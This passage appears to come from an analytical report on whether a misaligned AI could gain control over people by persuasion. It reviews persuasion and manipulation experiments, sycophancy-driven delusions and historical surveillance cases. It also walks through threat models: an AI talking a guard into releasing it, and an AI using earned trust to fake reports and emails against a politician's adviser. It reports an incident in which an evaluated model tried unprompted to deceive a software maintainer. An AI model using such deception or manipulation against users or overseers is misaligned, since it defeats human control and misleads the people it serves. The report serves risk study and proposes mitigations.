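Two of the results favour the defenders. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions in the final task, and the number of personal details they revealed grew faster from day to day. If this continued for years, the more an assistant knew about its user, the more the user would tell it. But both results come from exploratory analyses, and the chatbot was giving advice, not trying to persuade anyone of a position.

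A test of the defenders' reply would recruit people who had used the same assistant for at least a year and agreed to let researchers use their history. A current model would try to change their minds on a harmless local question and get them to act on it, for instance by attending a meeting. Researchers would randomly assign the model to receive no information about the person, a short survey, the person's full history, or a stranger's history. The instructions and the facts about the subject would be the same in every case. Comparing the person's own history with a stranger's would separate the effect of knowing the person from the effect of a familiar manner. Comparing both with the no-information group would show whether the person's own history makes persuasion stronger or the stranger's history only makes it weaker. Repeating the test with an older model would show whether the benefit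 grows as models improve, which is the result most relevant to a superintelligence.

Such a test need not be large. If final opinions vary by about 20 points among people who began with the same view, a standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

16 × 20² ÷ (effect in points)².

Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 256 people per group, whereas detecting 0.43 points would take about 35,000. A company that already holds the histories could therefore use a fairly small experiment to find out whether knowing someone for a long time gives an AI the large advantage that premise 2 needs. A result near zero would be evidence against that advantage in a single conversation, but not against an assistant gaining it by waiting months for the right moment. To test that, researchers would have to let an AI try to persuade people over months.

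## Experiments on how far AI can change beliefs and choices

Knowing about the listener adds less than one point, on a 100-point scale, to an AI's persuasive effect in a conversation. The conversation's total effect is much larger, and premise 3 depends on that total. If a guard opens the door, it doesn't matter whether the AI got him to do it by using his life story, making good arguments or wearing him down. Researchers have measured this total effect on opinions, donations, investments and simple choices. AI often influenced people substantially, but it seldom came close to determining what they did.

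### AI against expert persuaders

A later study led by Hackenburg, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against people who persuade competitively or professionally. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people discussed one of ten British policies for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or to an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

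The researchers gave the human side plenty of help. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's views and what the AI would have written in their place.

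| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their small improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

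Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. These figures may make the AI's influence sound closer to control than it was, because they count someone who moves from 45 to 55 the same as someone who moves from 5 to 95. An average shift of 13 points could move many mild opponents past the middle of the scale while leaving most firm opponents still opposed. Some people would probably have crossed without any persuasion, since answers to such questions vary when people are asked again.

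### Why the AI won

The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restricted AI used the same models and had the same knowledge of the subject and of people. If the AI had led because it chose better arguments or understood people better, it should have kept some of its lead with shorter messages. The lead therefore seems to come from the amount of information it delivered. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood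 them fell by only about 7.

The tie may understate how persuasive AI can be. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, which suits long messages, and a different approach might work better in 50 words. Tying with champions who had spent weeks preparing is also a strong result. It means an AI working at human pace can match a top debater, and the AI, unlike the debater, can talk to a million people at once.

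Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling added about the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If that trend continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, or some 5,900 words at the AI's usual density. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 25 minutes to read them, nearly twice as long as the typical conversation lasted. However fast a superintelligence could write, the person guarding it would read no faster, so persuading that person much more in the same time would take more persuasive claims.

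The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up. For a listener with 14 minutes and no search engine, an AI that invents plausible facts may be as persuasive as one that knows the subject.

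### Donations, and what was left months later

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. Six more people in every hundred donated with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave about 13p more.

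This is better evidence for premise 3 than a change of opinion would be, because people acted and it cost them money. But most people approve of giving to a children's charity, and nobody had much reason to refuse a few pence, whereas an official asked to hand over control of a power grid might resist.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after their conversation, people from the charity experiment received a new £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

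This fading matters less when people can't undo the decision. An AI that persuades a guard to open a door needs the guard to believe it only until the door is open. But a parliament that passes a law giving an AI more power can repeal it the following year, so the AI would have to keep persuading its members unless it had made repeal impossible by then.

### What manipulation adds

The AI in those experiments had instructions to inform people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether underhand methods would make a difference. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. People discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

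The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer the risky fund. For one group, it was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. For another, it could choose its own method but was instructed not to deceive. A third group read cards arguing for one side instead of talking to an AI, so the experiments measured the effect of a conversation compared with that of reading one-sided text.

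Afterwards, people could act on their views with what they believed was their own money. They could use part of a bonus to donate to a campaign group, invest in the strategy they had chosen, or pay for a trial of the supplement.

| Subject | Did the AI change beliefs more than the cards? | Did it change what people did with money? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | No detectable effect |
| Finance | Yes | Yes |
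| Health | Partly | No detectable effect |

In public policy, more people also signed a petition after talking to the AI. In health, the AI changed more minds than the cards only when instructed to manipulate people. Without those instructions, it strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. People found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The cards were also unusually persuasive on health. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so results from one country may not apply to another.

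Akbulut and colleagues had another AI search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. The model was no better at changing people's minds about policy when told to use the tactics, but it was somewhat better at strengthening beliefs about investments and reversing preferences between supplements.

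Some tactics may make a model less persuasive. People tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the differences. For example, a model may start appealing to guilt once a conversation is already going badly.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to settle a conflict, with help from an AI assistant. Some of the assistants had a hidden aim of steering people towards harmful options. Those given only this aim swayed people about as well as those also given established psychological strategies.

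So an AI can influence people without relying much on textbook manipulation tactics, and a filter that removed every guilt trip from its messages might leave most of its influence intact. These results also weaken the idea that a superintelligence would control people by understanding their weaknesses, since adding more psychology to today's models has done little to increase their influence. However, the studies tested well-known tactics, and a superintelligence might find ones that nobody has thought of.

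### Trusting an adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people keep listening to an AI that repeatedly misleads them unless somebody tells them the right answers.

In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the AI model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a given answer. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions they discussed. Only some people learned the correct answer after each conversation.

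The most demanding test was the third experiment, with 420 students. On the fifth question, which the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of students who adopted the AI's answer after a conversation.

| The AI's first four answers | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
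| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

About 3% would have switched by chance alone. Without feedback, the AI that had always been wrong did at least as well as the one that had always been right, and the ten-point difference between them could be due to chance.

Feedback more than halved the success of the AI that was always wrong. But when the AI that had been right four times began to mislead students, feedback made them more likely to believe it. An AI that wanted to deceive people about one important matter could therefore benefit from being honest about everything else, and the people who had checked its record most carefully might trust it most. A good record is stronger evidence of an adviser's ability than of what the adviser will do when it has something to gain.

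Feedback protected students less when they were unsure of their answer. In the first experiment, 61% of them accepted the AI's answer to such a question after seeing it get four in a row wrong, although about 40% might have switched anyway. When asked why the AI had been wrong so often, they rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, so they had not learned from its mistakes whether it was trying to deceive them.

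The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with ordinary participants acting as advisers. People adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisers' answer 65% of the time. Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI, so recognising it did little to stop them from adopting its answers.

These rates are far higher than those in the political experiments, partly because of the subject. Most people have their own reasons for their views on immigration, but someone who half remembers school physics has little basis for questioning a fluent explanation. Participants also lose nothing by being wrong. But if people had to supervise an AI whose work they could not follow, they would be more like the student with the physics question.

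### Steering choices without arguments

An AI can also influence people by controlling what happens to them when they choose. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) demonstrated this well before chatbots became common.

In their simplest task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if the choice paid off. An AI adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. It tried to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not simply give that square more.

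Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played a normal version of the game, until it could predict what a person would do next. They then trained the adversary by having it play against this network repeatedly, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. The adversary scored a point whenever the network chose the target square.

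When 157 new people played against the trained adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time. The adversary had learned to put rewards on the other square when people were unlikely to choose it, so most of that square's 25 rewards went unseen. It put rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it.

This is fairly direct evidence for premise 2, because the adversary's power came from a model of human behaviour. In simulations against the network, the adversary reached 76%, while one trained on a standard learning algorithm, without any human data, reached only 58%. But even the successful adversary was far from having full control. If people would otherwise have chosen each square half the time, a 70% preference removes about 0.12 of the 1 bit of uncertainty in each choice.

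The method also worked in two other tasks:

- People had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared, without any information about the person playing, and raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 turns.
- In an investment game of ten rounds, people could hand money to the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first to build trust, then repaid less, and gave nothing back in the last round. It earned more than one that repaid at random.

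Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make both players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap. An AI can therefore use a model of how people choose to pursue a fair goal as well as a selfish one.

The game with the squares came from a research competition, announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, to design the reward schedule that would bias people's choices most. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered a simple rule based on the idea that people like regularity. The rule rewarded choices of the target in a pattern that gradually unfolded as long as the person kept choosing it, and broke the pattern if they tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli's neural networks had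 reached with other participants.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their two entries beat all the others. The organisers' account is different. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that mathematical models of choice worked better than psychological principles, and Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule was built on a model called CATIE. The accounts may differ because the competition had separate tracks for fixed schedules and for schedules that reacted to each choice.

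Whichever entry won, an entry based on one good idea about people did about as well as a network trained on data from hundreds of people. That may mean the task leaves little room for improvement, since the rules force every entrant to reward both options equally. In real life, someone who controls the rewards can usually offer a larger one for the choice they want.

The steering led people to act slightly against their own interests. Under the pattern-based rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6 and so earned about three cents less.

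### Games of strategy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so they can break any promise they have made. In 2022, Meta reported that its program Cicero had scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in 40 online games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) analysed the messages from about two dozen new games between Cicero and people, and concluded that Cicero won mainly through better planning and was still weak at deception and persuasion. Beating people at Diplomacy therefore doesn't show that an AI can control them. But Cicero is much older than the models in the debating experiments, so its weakness at persuasion is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

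In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of informal "AI box" role-plays. He played a confined AI in a private text chat and more than once persuaded the person playing its guard to let it out. The players kept the transcripts secret, so nobody can tell whether his arguments would also have worked on a real guard.

### What participants could not do, and what they did not risk

Real guards can phone a colleague for a second opinion. In the DeepMind experiments, people could not leave the browser window, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to looking things up. The researchers needed these rules to know what had caused any change, but the rules removed the chance to check with another source. Participants had also agreed to a conversation, which an AI trying to influence an official would first have to arrange. In these respects, the experiments probably overstate what the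 same AI could do to a cautious person at work.

Participants in these experiments also had little to lose. The most anyone could give up was a few pounds, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that ethics rules out causing participants real harm. High stakes might make people more careful. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, and the people in charge of an AI would presumably know a lot about it. But high stakes can also make people afraid and hasty, and a false warning that patients are about to die might sway a real operator more than any policy argument would sway a volunteer.

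None of these experiments asked people to do something clearly against their own interests, such as risking their job, so they do not test the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted for that kind of persuasion. That limit may matter less than it seems to, because a skilful persuader would try to change what people think their interests are. For example, a guard who believes that the building is on fire has good reason to open the door. But if several people must approve a decision, the AI would have to mislead each of them.

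The effects of months of contact are also unknown. Suppose each conversation adds 13 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, roughly the share that lasted a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments. The total just after each conversation, x, then settles where

x = 13 + 0.4x,

which gives about 22 points. With monthly conversations, the influence would level off well short of control. But if the AI talked to the person every day and 90% survived from one conversation to the next, the same formula would give 130 points, which is more than the whole scale. The formula must break down before then, because people would run out of new arguments to hear, or would start to argue back. Nobody has measured where that happens.

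The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, and no experiment can include a superintelligence. Researchers can still test whether new models get better at choosing what to say, the change that would matter most. To remove the advantage of volume, they could limit each new model to 50-word messages at human speed and compare it with the same kind of well-prepared debaters. In Hackenburg's study, AI had no lead over the debaters under these limits. If a lead appeared and grew steadily from one model to the next, the human limit on reading speed would offer much less protection.

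## Trust and manipulation in deployed AI systems

In the persuasion experiments, people used an AI for a few minutes and had no history with it. Someone who uses the same assistant every day has usually found it to be right. That assistant might mislead its user without being especially persuasive, because the user has little reason to doubt one false answer among hundreds of good ones.

### Trust earned by being right

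The early 2026 online post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a busy politician whose AI tries to convince her that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She has learned to listen to the AI because she once dismissed its warnings about an infrastructure bill, and her state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

Over a month, the AI tells her about the adviser in its usual helpful tone. Her chief of staff mentions that he has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think-tank report with the finding that his foreign policy advice has been poor. It also fakes some emails from constituents about an issue he told her to ignore, and pushes real ones to the top of her inbox. When she asks for evidence in the adviser's favour, it gives her the weakest it can find.

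The politician can become too suspicious of her adviser if she doesn't know that the reports against him share a source. Suppose she initially sees a 10% chance that he is disloyal, then receives six reports, each twice as likely to appear if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, her odds rise from 1:9 to 64:9, or a probability of 88%. If all six come from one AI, they should count as one report at most, which would raise her odds only to 2:9, or 18%.

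An AI's record of good advice would not protect a user from being misled later. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that it would mislead her if it had something to gain. Until it could gain by misleading her, such an AI would give the same good advice as an honest one, so a thousand good answers should leave her estimate at 5%. Yet she has a practical reason to trust it because, according to the post, people who distrust their AI will work more slowly and lose out to rivals who don't.

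The post suggests only that an AI could convince people of slightly outlandish things, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. It also assumes an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and is trying hard to deceive them.

### How many people rely on AI

One objection is that AI will spread too slowly, especially in government, to reach the people it would need to influence. According to the post, AI is already in government. In January 2026, for instance, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Officials will therefore have access to AI, but they may not defer to it.

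*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. About half used chatbots, including about a quarter who used them daily. Roughly seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and about three-quarters of people aged 65 or over never used a chatbot.

More adults also use chatbots to look things up than to get advice. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, which draws on the same survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

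The objection therefore has some force against an AI that has to reach everybody, but less against one that has to reach a single official, because the politician in the example hears much of the false story from her staff, a think tank and her constituents. People who avoid chatbots can also still encounter AI elsewhere. Six in ten of the adults in the survey read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

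People who use an assistant can reveal a lot to it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, which contained 2,050 notes that the system had saved for use in later conversations. Users had asked for only 4% of these notes. Just over half of all the notes contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. The notes of 35% of participants included health information, although OpenAI's policy is to save such information only on request. Users can read and delete the notes.

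Judging by the experiments on personalisation, a file like this would make an AI's arguments only slightly more persuasive. It might help the AI more in deciding what to lie about, since an assistant that remembers years of conversations could learn which subjects its user never checks.

### How often people check

Another objection is that people are stubborn, particularly about things they have reason not to believe. The post answers that a useful AI changes their reasons. People tend to believe sources that have served them well, authorities, the people around them, and whatever they hear often. An AI that a whole office uses every day could benefit from all these habits.

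In the Pew survey, four in ten Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and about two-thirds thought it was advancing too fast. But people can dislike AI in general and still rely on their own assistant. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using AI may lead people to trust it, as the argument predicts, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

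Whether people check chatbots' answers matters more. In a survey by F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, 29.9% of people said they did so regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. People may check less often than they say, because about nine in ten respondents considered checking to be mostly or fully their own responsibility, and few people like to admit neglecting a duty.

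People may also check AI's work less as it gets more polished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* was based on nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude, according to The Decoder. When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in other conversations, and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Some may have checked the work later, outside the chat.

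PsyPost describes an experiment in which people who consulted a chatbot followed more than 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its incorrect advice. This suggests that people often can't tell which answers are wrong, so checking only a minority of them may not be enough.

People take more care when they know the stakes are high. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that many people check AI search answers about health and politics against traditional sources. This weakens the politician example, since dismissing a trusted adviser is the kind of decision that people look into. An AI would be much less likely to be caught inserting a false detail in a routine briefing, though this would usually achieve less.

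### Whether the truth gets through

The remaining objection is that someone will expose the lie, most likely a person it harms. According to the post, the truth might not reach the politician, because the AI chooses what she reads and can summarise its critics unfairly. If the adviser defends himself in person, she may treat what he says as one argument against many. The post cites tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The public eventually accepted that it was not, so the example shows only that a lie can last for years, but that may be long enough for an AI that needs a few months.

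If a chatbot misled people about the news today, most would still hear the truth from other sources. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, and only 1% called AI their main source. But a third of those who got news from chatbots had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. A chatbot that misled these users would also be advising them on whether to believe the journalists who could expose it.

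Readers can click through to the original source, and those who do so from a chatbot are more likely than search users to want to verify the news. Checking the source protects them only if it has a different author, and they may not be able to tell whether it does.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members give an award to comments that change their minds. The comments were not labelled as AI-written, and members did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned one of three versions of the AI to reply to each post. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers replies to 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers excluded those since deleted.

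| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned an award |
|---|---|
| Forum members | 2.7% |
| AI trained on earlier award-winning comments | 9.0% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that also had the person's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |

The personal details made little difference, as in most of the personalisation experiments. The 1.2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

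The AI's lead over human commenters is harder to interpret. Nobody assigned posts to the humans at random, and many of them may have put little effort into their comments, whereas the AI wrote 16 drafts of each comment and another AI picked the best. Still, the version with personal details did better than 98% of the forum's experts, members who had earned at least 30 awards. An award can also mean only that someone reconsidered part of an opinion, and everyone on this forum had asked to hear opposing arguments.

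The AI also invented life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that its personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers did not measure how much of the AI's success came from such claims rather than from its arguments. They reported that no user raised a suspicion during the experiment that an AI had written the comments. This is the best evidence for the part of the politician example in which one AI writes to her posing as many different constituents.

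The experiment caused an outcry once the forum's moderators learned of it. They objected that the researchers had manipulated members without consent and broken the forum's rules against AI comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

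The Washington Post (2025) reported that a university ethics committee reviewed the project in advance, and that Reddit was making its own demands. According to the moderators, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The Decoder reported that the team then decided not to publish.

Evidence on covert influence is scarce because testing the argument from earned trust requires people who suspect nothing, and study participants who have given informed consent know that something is going on.

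### Delusions and selected facts

An AI that shows people only favourable evidence can mislead them without saying anything false, and the post suggests, without arguing at length, that this will often be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show that a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever the user seems to think could mislead even a perfectly rational user in this way, without aiming to convince them of anything.

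Suppose vaccines are safe but a user worries that they are dangerous. Each day brings two relevant news items, each with a 40% chance of being alarming. An impartial chatbot that mentions one at random will pick an alarming item 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that looks for an alarming item to match the user's worry will find one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Every alarming item multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. If the user begins undecided and assumes the chatbot is impartial, hearing twelve more alarming items than reassuring ones will make them 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

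Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds. A chatbot that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts made half of the simulated users 99% sure of a falsehood. This happened less often when the chatbot could report only true facts, or when users knew it might be sycophantic, but even both safeguards together did not eliminate the problem. The chatbot limited to true facts misled more of the warned users than the one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. However, the simulated users had nobody else to talk to, and a real person's friends might supply the missing facts.

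The model is meant to explain "delusional spirals", in which long conversations with a chatbot convince people of outlandish things. Chandra and colleagues retell a press account of an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but the spiral continued. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has collected almost 300 such cases.

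*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

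Most of these chats were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on histories from similar conversations and found that they still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals. Many of Moore and colleagues' participants came from a support group, so their logs show what happens in a spiral but not how common spirals are. The logs also can't show whether a person would have become deluded without the chatbot.

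Some families and users have sued AI companies. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits against OpenAI from November 2025, which include allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide, and Chandra and colleagues count five wrongful-death suits. The claims in these suits are allegations, so they are much weaker evidence than the chat logs.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The AI rated 0.076% as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, it found signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Claude more often distorted reality by validating what users already believed than by inventing things. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated,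 they gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so training an AI to please users could make the problem worse.

These rates do not measure how many people are affected. If the 0.048% of conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who had one conversation a day would have a 16% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. If a small number of vulnerable people accounted for nearly all of them, the risk to everyone else would be close to zero. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which case is closer to the truth, because they analysed each conversation separately. They also think their figures are probably too low, since people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so.

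The delusion cases partly support the argument from knowledge, because they show people trusting a chatbot over their own families. But the trust came from flattery more than from a record of being right, and the chatbots mostly agreed with beliefs users already had. An AI with its own goal would have to lead people to a belief it chose, which is probably harder.

### From one person to many

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI model under evaluation at Britain's AI Security Institute tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project in July 2026, though no one had told it to deceive. The maintainer refused to cooperate, but the institute warned that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

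Such a record shows that an AI can attempt this, but not how often attempts succeed, because people can report only the deceptions they notice. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts to rank, by risk, five scenarios in which an AI persuades staff at an AI company to weaken their control of it. Almost every scenario received every rank from most to least risky, largely because the experts disagreed about how well persuasion would work.

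None of the documented cases comes close to decisive control, and there is reason to expect that they would be hard to scale up, because each additional person who hears a lie might expose it. If each person independently has a 5% chance of checking a lie and exposing it, a lie told to 100 people has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of going unexposed. An AI that relies on earned trust is therefore most dangerous where one person can make an irreversible decision alone.

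The calculation assumes that people check independently. If all 100 ask the same AI whether the story is true, or read reports that it wrote, their checks may amount to one check or none. The post therefore recommends that governments avoid large memory banks shared between copies of an AI, and that they let AIs with conflicting goals expose each other's lies. A simpler precaution would be to keep some sources of information that no AI has written, selected or summarised, and have people consult them before making irreversible decisions.

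## Historical cases of better-informed powers facing human coordination

An AI that could mislead one official might still fail against thousands of people acting together. No experiment has tested this, but governments and armies have often known far more about their opponents than their opponents knew about them, and those cases give some idea of how much this advantage helps.

### What the Stasi knew

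Few organisations have known as much about ordinary people as the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. By 1988 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the authority that later kept its files. Together they made up roughly one in 59 of the country's 16.4 million or so people. Over the decades, probably more than half a million people informed for it.

The Stasi's offices contained about 61,000 metres of records in 1989–90, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Tasks and structure*. If a metre holds 5,000 pages and a page takes a minute to read, one person would need nearly 3,000 working years to read them all. The Stasi therefore had far more information than it could put together, a problem a superintelligence would not have.

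The Stasi did know its organised opponents well. In June 1989 it reported that there were about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members, about 60 of whom it considered the hard core. It had informers in many of these groups. The members knew that informers existed but usually not who they were, so the Stasi also knew more about the contest than its opponents did.

On 31 August 1989 the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another 17 June was about to break out. He meant the revolt of June 1953, in which 500,000 people took part before the authorities crushed it (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). One commander answered that it would not happen, because the Stasi was there to prevent it. The commander from Leipzig said that the mood was bad but the state's power was secure.

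Four days later, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig with banners calling for an open country. From 25 September people marched in the city every Monday, and more than 300,000 came on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell three days later, ten weeks after Mielke's meeting, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist.

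### Opinions that people hid from one another

In *Now out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained why the East European revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise. People who hated their governments pretended to support them because open opposition was dangerous, which Kuran calls preference falsification. They thereby misled one another about how many would join an uprising. In early 1990 he had a polling institute ask East Germans whether they had expected the revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

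Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, had already found the same pattern in Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. The Soviet Union kept supporting him until his last few weeks in power. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against him from exile, privately doubted it could succeed.

In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards of siding with the stronger party against the discomfort of lying about what they think. The more people seem to support the government, the greater the rewards for joining them. He measures how close a society is to revolution as the shift in public support that a revolution would bring minus the jump in expected support needed to start it.

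Suppose two countries have no open opposition to their governments. In the first, opposition would grow to 80% of the population once people expected more than 50% to join, which gives a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the second, it would grow to 100% once people expected more than 20% to join, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The second country is much closer to revolution, even though neither has any visible opposition.

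A secret police force could watch everybody and still be surprised, because what it saw was mostly pretence. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran says there would be no such surprises if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. This history is less reassuring about AI, because East Germans were careful around anyone who might be an informer, whereas many people now tell a chatbot things they would not tell a colleague. A system that read millions of these conversations could come close to detecting people's real preferences.

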